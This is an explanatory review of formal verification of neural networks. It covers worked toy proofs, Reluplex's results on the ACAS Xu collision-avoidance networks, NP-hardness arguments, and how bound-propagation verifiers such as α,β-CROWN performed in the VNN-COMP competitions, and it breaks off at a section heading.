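# Formal verification of large neural networks and foundation models: what has been proved and why it does not yet scale

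## What a formal guarantee says, and what it would mean for a large model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for the factorial function always stops and returns the right number, as Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Engineers have since verified compilers and operating-system kernels, but the proofs take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites the seL4 kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof.

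Neural networks are a newer target for formal verification. They are programs too, but their weights are set by training rather than by a programmer, and nobody can tell what a network does by reading its weights. Researchers have run an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still describes verifying neural networks as an open problem.

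The oldest motive for verifying neural networks is the control of physical machines, where one bad output can kill someone. Another is the risk of attack. Minor vandalism on a stop sign can make a car's vision network miss it, and a small edit to a piece of malware may carry it past a neural detector. Language models face jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, add that filters placed around a model are no help once its weights are public, because an attacker can remove them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents, language models that take actions as well as write text, need guarantees beyond good benchmark results. Some AI safety researchers also want proofs because they expect future systems to face situations that no tester thought of.

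The systems range in size from a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons to open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In between are image classifiers, a vision network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, and small transformers (the architecture behind language models). Some researchers verify the software a model writes or the actions it proposes instead of the model itself.

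### A network small enough to prove things about

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function to the results. In verification work that function is often ReLU, which returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples.

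Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and 13 parameters, three of which are zero:

```
h1 = ReLU( 0.33·x1 + 0.20·x2 )
h2 = ReLU( −0.10·x1 + 1.13·x2 )
h3 = ReLU( 1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2 )
y  = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07
```

The network outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to return approximately the larger input. Proving this requires specifying which inputs the claim covers and how much error is acceptable.

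A verification problem is to determine whether the output f(x) satisfies a property for every x in a set X. The set and the property together make up the specification. Here, let X contain every pair of numbers between 0 and 10, and let the property be that y lies within 0.1 of the larger input. Both of Bollig's values pass, but the claim is false because the inputs 10 and 0 give 10.853. An input in X that breaks the property is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Counterexamples fill slightly less than 4% of the square, so ten random tests would miss them about two times in three.

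Now shrink X to the pairs between 1 and 10. The sum inside h2 can no longer fall below −1 + 1.13 = 0.13, so that ReLU never switches off, and neither does the one in h1. Only h3 can switch, which leaves two cases:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h3 = 0 and y − x2 = 0.07 − 0.0048·x1 − 0.0028·x2.
- If x1 > x2, then y − x1 = 0.07 − 0.0057·x1 − 0.0019·x2.

On this smaller square, both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.0624. These bounds prove the property for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But the proof depends heavily on the set it covers, and the theorem becomes false if one edge of the square moves from 1 to 0.

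The case for testing is also strong. Donaldson quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, then describes leaving formal methods for randomised testing after twelve years. Proofs did not scale, while random tests found real bugs in programs with millions of lines, and developers fixed them. Anyone who proposes to verify a large model has to address that experience, since a weak guarantee about the actual system may be more useful than a strong one about a toy system.

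### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs automatically. It returns one of three answers about the property: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. Unknown means the verifier gave up or ran out of time, so this answer gives no information about the network.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. For the square from 0 to 10 above, a sound verifier may return "violated" or "unknown" but never "proved". A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, as in the two cases above, is complete for a network of this kind. Because a false answer is much worse than no answer, Ladner and colleagues' competition rules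 give 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, give nothing for "unknown", and subtract 150 for an incorrect result.

Most practical methods start by computing a range that is certain to contain each value in the network, one layer after another, which takes less computation than checking cases. When x1 and x2 each range from 1 to 10, simple arithmetic puts h2 between 0.13 and 11.2, h3 between 0 and 9.27, and the output y between 0.31 and 19.74. The true range of y is 1.06 to 10.04. So y never exceeds 12, but a sound verifier that relied on the computed ranges alone could not prove it and would have to answer "unknown". The ranges are loose because h2 is largest when x2 is large and x1 is small, while h3 is largest in the opposite case, and the arithmetic adds the two maxima as if both could occur at once.

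Verifiers described as "sound" usually prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between a full-precision network and its deployed version, and reports constructions that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. Numerical details also affect counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues concede that an input very close to the boundary of a property may or may not count as a violation, depending on how the network is run. For most purposes this problem is minor and can be fixed, but a proof about a deployed system has to cover that system's arithmetic.

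### What verifiers usually prove

Nobody can state as a theorem that an image classifier is correct, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that definition probably would not need the network.

Researchers therefore settle for properties that they can write down. The most popular is local robustness, which means that the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten 7, stored as 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. The property holds if the network gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1. A counterexample would be a slightly altered 7 that the network labels as, say, a 1.

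This theorem guarantees less than the word "robust" suggests. It covers only one image and its near neighbours, so a different image of a 7 needs a new proof. The property also does not require the original label to be right, so a network that labels every image a 3 counts as robust. Other properties are closer to what a user would care about. Bollig lists fairness, for example, which requires that changing only a sensitive feature such as gender must not change a loan decision. Controllers allow some of the clearest specifications, because their inputs are physical quantities and the forbidden actions are easy to name. For instance, if there is an obstacle to the right, the output must not be "right".

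A certificate is a checkable guarantee about a model. The two expressions for Bollig's network form an absolute certificate, which anyone can check by hand. Other certificates hold only with a stated confidence. Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random from some distribution and the model handles them all correctly. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.99^300 is about 0.049), so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This guarantee applies to ordinary use if ordinary inputs resemble the distribution, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

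### From numbers to prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end of the response. The context length is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

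A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text. A machine could in principle try them all, but one that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower bound, which is that a sound verifier that can query the model but not look inside it needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

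A large number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out a proof. With 256 shades of grey, a 784-pixel image can take about 10^1888 forms, yet verifiers routinely handle neighbourhoods of such images without enumerating them. Because pixel values are numbers, a neighbourhood is a simple box, and a verifier can carry the whole box through the network's arithmetic at once, much as two lines of algebra covered every point in a square. But tokens are entries in a list, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "safe" to "unsafe". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a proof about all inputs is tractable only where the set has a compact symbolic description, such as a pattern that every prompt in it matches. "Every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens" is a short description, but it gives a verifier no structure to exploit.

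A classifier gives one answer per image, while a language model defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. The last step in computing those probabilities is usually softmax, a formula that, before rounding, gives every token a probability above zero. Any string of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing if the software samples from the full distribution. A theorem that such a model never produces a certain text would be false, so the useful question is how small the probability of that text is. Wadhwa and colleagues note that existing verifiers target networks whose input determines a single output and do not handle the repeated random sampling of tokens.

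### Cost, loose bounds and the specification

Three different things can stop a proof, and writers on the subject often run them together under the word "scale".

One obstacle is the amount of computation. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Memory is also a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports computing bounds for a network whose main layer takes up about 4 gigabytes. On a single graphics processor, with a batch of 2,048 inputs, the calculation's memory use peaked at nearly 27 gigabytes. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti,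 Arceri and colleagues) contrasts the competition's networks, most of which have at most a few million parameters, with language models that can have hundreds of billions. It also points out that a developer has to verify each model only once. However, every update creates a new model that needs its own proof.

The second obstacle is that the bounds that are practical to compute are loose. The range up to 19.74 came from a single hidden layer, and in a deeper network each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing a tighter method with simple interval arithmetic in parts of a network. The resulting bounds differed from the tighter ones by up to 5.6 on a network with four layers and by up to 792 on one with six. Both sets of bounds were sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred is usually vacuous, meaning true but too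 loose to prove anything useful. A calculation simple enough to finish on a large model can therefore still return "unknown".

The last is the specification. Albarghouthi reports that many verification researchers, himself included, think asking the right question is harder than answering it. He had aircraft controllers in mind, where an expert can at least name the dangerous situations. For a language model, the desired property is usually something like "never help anyone cause serious harm", and Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They substitute a fixed program that accepts or rejects each response, and their guarantees hold relative to that program. Better hardware would make proofs faster and better mathematics would tighten the bounds, but neither would define harm.

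## ACAS Xu: exact proofs for a small collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, compares the aircraft it controls (the ownship) with a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers computed a score for every advisory in advance and stored the scores in a lookup table.

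The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for existing avionics hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to approximate the table, and reports that they did as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the table with binary decision diagrams, a data structure from logic, instead.

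Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to prove properties of a prototype made of 45 such networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the angle to it (θ), its heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. A separate network runs for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers rounded to nine values. Every network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

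Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such testing is not enough for a neural network, which also produces advisories for the infinitely many situations between the simulated ones.

### A property in feet and radians

ACAS Xu has the usual advantages of a controller for anyone writing a specification, and the original table also gives a reference to compare against. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and it requires that "clear of conflict" must not get the best score:

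```
For every input with
    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800             (feet)
    −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06            (radians)
    ψ ≥ 3.10                    (radians; π is exactly head-on)
    v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960    (feet per second)
the outputs satisfy
    y_clear > min(y_weak_left, y_weak_right, y_strong_left, y_strong_right)
```

The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

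The property is also modest. Any of the four turns would satisfy it, including a turn in the wrong direction. At these speeds the aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in under a second, so a useful warning would have to come much earlier. The property applies to only about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs. It also constrains only a single advisory. Proving that a series of advisories prevents a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move.

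### Four patterns, three cases

The exact method is easiest to see on a network with one input and two ReLUs:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),    for x between −2 and 2
```

The claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1. As in Bollig's network, once each ReLU is fixed as off (output zero) or on, only a linear formula remains. The inputs that produce this pattern of states also satisfy simple linear inequalities. Two ReLUs allow four patterns:

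| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs with this pattern | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none: x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 | – |

The last pattern is impossible, and the claim holds in the other three, so f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the range. The method is exact because it uses the true formula in each case. If the claim had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, the second row would have given a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

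With more inputs, checking each pattern means solving a linear program, which is the problem of determining whether any point satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but an ACAS Xu network has up to 2^300 patterns.

A solver can save work by skipping impossible patterns like this one. If it assumes that the first ReLU is off, then x is at most 0, so x − 1 is at most −1 and the second ReLU must also be off. The solver doesn't need to check the case where the second is on. In a large network, one assumption about a ReLU near the input can determine whether many later ReLUs are on or off.

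### How Reluplex works

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and adds support for ReLUs. It searches for an input that breaks the property:

1. **Write the search as constraints.** Each weighted sum in the network becomes a linear equation. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. Further constraints keep the inputs inside the region and require the outputs to violate the property.
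2. **Solve the linear part.** The simplex method ignores the ReLUs at first. It starts with a value for every variable and shifts variables until all of them are within their limits. If one is outside its limits and no shift can help, this case contains no counterexample.
3. **Repair the ReLUs.** Some pairs may now be inconsistent, for example with 0 going in and 0.5 coming out. Reluplex changes one of the two values to match the other, then returns to step 2 if the change has pushed another variable outside its limits.
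4. **Split if repairs keep failing.** After five repairs to the same ReLU, the solver considers two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
5. **Tighten the limits.** Throughout the search, the solver uses the equations to narrow the range of each variable. A ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split.

The search stops when it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, which give a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

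Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two ReLUs whose output always equals its input. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. This forces one ReLU to output 0.5 while its input is still 0, so the solver raises that ReLU's input to 0.5 too. The equations then set the network's input to 0.5, which gives a solution without any splits.

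On the ACAS Xu networks, after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could often determine the state of all the others. It also tracked which split had caused a contradiction, so if a contradiction at the eighth split already followed from the fifth, it could undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

Katz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

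### What Reluplex proved

The ten properties produced 171 queries, each pairing one property with one network. The times below are totals over the networks for which the solver reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
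| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
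| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of the queries, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computation. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries with a limit of four hours each. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

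Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. Even in a domain this well understood, experts had written a plausible property that did not describe what they wanted. Excusing violations after the fact is risky, since it could make any network pass, but here the explanation was at least specific.

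The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, whose advisory for that input disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The running times are hard to predict. A larger input region generally makes a query harder, and property 7, which timed out, covers the whole range of all five inputs. When Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around one point, the proof took 6 seconds if each input could move by up to 0.01 and about four hours if it could move by up to 0.1. But the regions for properties 3 and 9 have nearly the same volume, and property 3 took 11 minutes per network on average while property 9 took 28 hours on its single network.

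### The same networks today

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, lists Reluplex as superseded by a newer solver, Marabou. The annual verification competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark. All seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* entered the ACAS Xu benchmark, although one relies on sampling, so its positive answers are not proofs.

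The competition rules allow at most six hours for all the queries in a benchmark combined, on one rented cloud machine, whereas Reluplex needed about ten days. The six hours are a limit, not a measured running time. The benchmark is now routine enough to appear in software documentation. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* walks users through property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours.

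Faster hardware is only part of the reason. The verifier in the MathWorks example splits the input region instead of the ReLUs. It cuts the region into smaller boxes, computes approximate bounds for each box, and cuts again wherever the bounds are too loose. This works well with five inputs, because halving a box along every side gives only 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same to the neighbourhood of a 784-pixel image would give 2^784, or about 10^236. Part of the progress on ACAS Xu therefore depends on the network having few inputs, unlike image classifiers and language models.

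### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also claim that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where someone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast algorithm for any one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

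The proof that verification is this hard starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The proof turns any such formula into a network and a property, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Suppose for now that each input is exactly 1 (true) or 0 (false). Three small pieces of network are enough:

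```
not(a)       = 1 − a
or(a, b, c)  = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
and(all)     = the sum of the clause outputs
```

The "or" piece outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and outputs 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU is what stops the output from rising above 1 when several inputs are true. Take this formula, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) use in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*:

```
(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)
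```

Setting X1 and X2 to 1 and the others to 0 makes each clause output 1, so the network outputs 3. In general, the network for a formula with m clauses can output m if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Proving that the output never reaches m is therefore equivalent to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

But the inputs of a network are real numbers, and a proof has to deal with the values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to each input that was supposed to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it does not. In fact it lets 0.5 through, and if every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause outputs 1. The original construction would therefore treat every formula as satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty piece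 with

```
ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2
```

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The property then also requires each of these outputs to be zero, and the construction works.

Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the evidence to check. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that whenever a violating input exists, there is one with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern, which needs one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. According to their 2021 paper, Katz and colleagues' extended version repaired the first error in a slightly different way but left the second. The conclusion still holds despite both errors, and the 2022 paper extends membership in NP to every activation function made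 of finitely many straight pieces.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks, such as those with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, every exact verifier will be slow on some family of networks. But the networks in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, and training on aircraft data may never produce anything like them.

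There is evidence that trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of patterns a network actually uses is typically far below the theoretical maximum, both before and during training. Reluplex's results are consistent with this, since property 3 took about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than 2^300. But individual queries can still be hard, and five of the ACAS Xu queries timed out.

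The theorem also does not imply that the number of parameters is what makes verification hard. Bollig points out that without nonlinear functions, verification reduces to a linear program, however many weights the network has. Sälzer and Lange show that for any fixed number of ReLUs, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. But this bound treats the time needed to check every pattern of 300 ReLUs as a constant, however long that takes.

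The number of inputs also matters. A network with d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n ReLUs per layer has at most on the order of n^(kd) linear pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, with 50 ReLUs in each layer, that is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below the roughly 10^90 conceivable on/off patterns but still much too large to enumerate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, no algorithm can do essentially better than enumeration in the worst case.

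Having few inputs does not always make verification easier either. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, provided the network can be arbitrarily deep. They also show that approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Computing approximate bounds can save time, but a verifier that is fast on every network cannot guarantee that its bounds will always be reasonably tight.

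## The 2025 verification competition: how bounds on networks work and where they fail

The annual VNN-COMP competition is probably the best public record of how far verifiers get with approximate bounds. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, so Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. The ranking covers the 16 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for, and another nine benchmarks made up an extended track.

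Each benchmark is a set of queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit, often under two minutes. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A team could choose 64 processor cores without a graphics processor (GPU), or fewer cores and one GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. An unsolved query is therefore one that a tool could not settle quickly on modest hardware. The tools might have settled some of these queries with more time.

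On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the totals compare the tools with each other but do not measure how much of the problem remains unsolved. When one tool reports "proved" and another "violated", the organisers run the counterexample to settle which is right. A team therefore loses 150 points for a false proof only if a rival finds a counterexample.

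| Tool | Score in 2025 (at most 1,600) | Answers accepted (of 2,699) | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 12 |

In the July 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. Vibecheck came second. It is a new verifier that its developers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. α,β-CROWN won again. It combines linear bounds (CROWN), adjustable slopes (α) and a way of handling case splits (β), and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination.

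### Intervals and sloping lines

The ranges for Bollig's network came from the cheapest method, interval bound propagation. If a layer computes y = Wx + b, its ranges follow from those of the layer before:

```
lower(y) = W⁺·lower(x) + W⁻·upper(x) + b
upper(y) = W⁺·upper(x) + W⁻·lower(x) + b
```

Here W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and W⁻ keeps the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

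The earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a maximum of 1 for x between −2 and 2. Over that range, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives f(x) ≤ 2 − 0 = 2. As in Bollig's network, the bound is loose because the method does not account for the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

CROWN keeps some of that information by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Suppose the value z going into a ReLU ranges from l to u. If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU returns exactly 0 or exactly z, and no approximation is necessary. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and CROWN uses

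```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l)/(u − l),     with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line goes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it below the graph. For the example, an upper bound on f needs the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(x − 1), because of the minus sign:

```
ReLU(x)      ≤  x/2 + 1                    (l = −2, u = 2)
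ReLU(x − 1)  ≥  α·(x − 1)                  (l = −3, u = 1)
f(x)         ≤  x/2 + 1 − α·(x − 1)
```

With α = 0, the last line has a maximum of 2, at x = 2, so CROWN does no better than intervals. With α = 1, the maximum is 3, at x = −2, which is worse. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5 everywhere.

Plain CROWN fixes the slopes in advance, while its extension α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient steps until the bound stops improving. Every set of slopes it tries gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness.

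In a deep network, CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each undecided ReLU with one of its two lines. It ends with a single linear function of the d inputs, A·x + c. If every input can move by up to ε from a given point x₀, the largest value of that function is

```
A·x₀ + c + ε·(|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |A_d|)
```

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of α brings the bound in the example below 1.5. The two lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, and the upper line form a triangle around the graph of each ReLU. For ReLU(x), the triangle's corners are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, where convex means that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

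At x = 1, the triangle for ReLU(x) includes 1.5, although the true value is 1. The triangle for ReLU(x − 1) includes 0, which is correct. Together they allow f(1) = 1.5. No method that gives each neuron its own convex region can exclude this combination, because each region is already as small as it can be.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They found that even solving the relaxed problem exactly did little to close the gap on the image classifiers they tested, so spending more computation on the same relaxation has limited value. Verifiers can get past the barrier by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several neurons at once, as α,β-CROWN does. Splitting the problem is the more general method.

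### What a split achieves

Branch and bound is the name for the method in MathWorks' ACAS Xu example, which splits again wherever a bound is still too loose. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and f(x) = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) is exactly x, so f(x) ≤ x − α·(x − 1). With α = 1 this is x − (x − 1) = 1.

One split proves that f(x) ≤ 1, even though the neuron for ReLU(x − 1) is still undecided in the case x ≥ 0. The exact method in the previous section needed three cases. With interval bounds, splitting the input would never finish this proof. On a piece from a to b above x = 1, the upper bound is b − (a − 1), which is 1 plus the width of the piece, so it stays above 1 however narrow the pieces are.

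Here the split restricts the input, so a verifier can continue with x between 0 and 2. In a deep network, the verifier usually splits on a neuron in the middle, and the inputs that turn this neuron on do not form a box. It could handle such a condition by solving a linear program for every case, but that would be slow. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound as a term with a multiplier β ≥ 0.

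Suppose the aim is now a lower bound on f in the case x ≥ 0, and the verifier keeps the original ranges. ReLU(x) is x, and the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is (x + 2)/4, which gives

```
f(x)  ≥  x − (x + 2)/4            =  0.75·x − 0.5
f(x)  ≥  0.75·x − 0.5 − β·x       for any β ≥ 0, because x ≥ 0
```

Without β, the minimum over the full range is −2, at x = −2, which is outside this case. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.5. The true minimum is 0, which CROWN reaches if it recalculates the range of x − 1 after the split. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this reduces each case to matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once.

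The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so the method works when the bounds close most of them after a few splits.

### What the winner solved

α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks from both tracks show where that happens. "Free inputs" is the number of inputs that can vary within a query, which researchers call the effective input dimension.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
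|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor scenes | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| CORA, digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
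| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%. The tiny networks in safeNLP inflate this figure, since they account for 1,080 of the queries. All 124 failures came from the four image benchmarks CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and MetaRoom.

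The rates on individual benchmarks also need careful interpretation. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks and removed most or all of the images that a plain CROWN-like method could already verify, so the tool would do better on a random sample of images. On the other hand, a query also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample, which requires a good search but no bounds. α,β-CROWN solved 153 CORA queries, but only 22 of them by proof.

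In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes this list as input. Each proof covers the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings of a sentence. A rewording that is not in the set may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model itself.

### Why parameter count misleads

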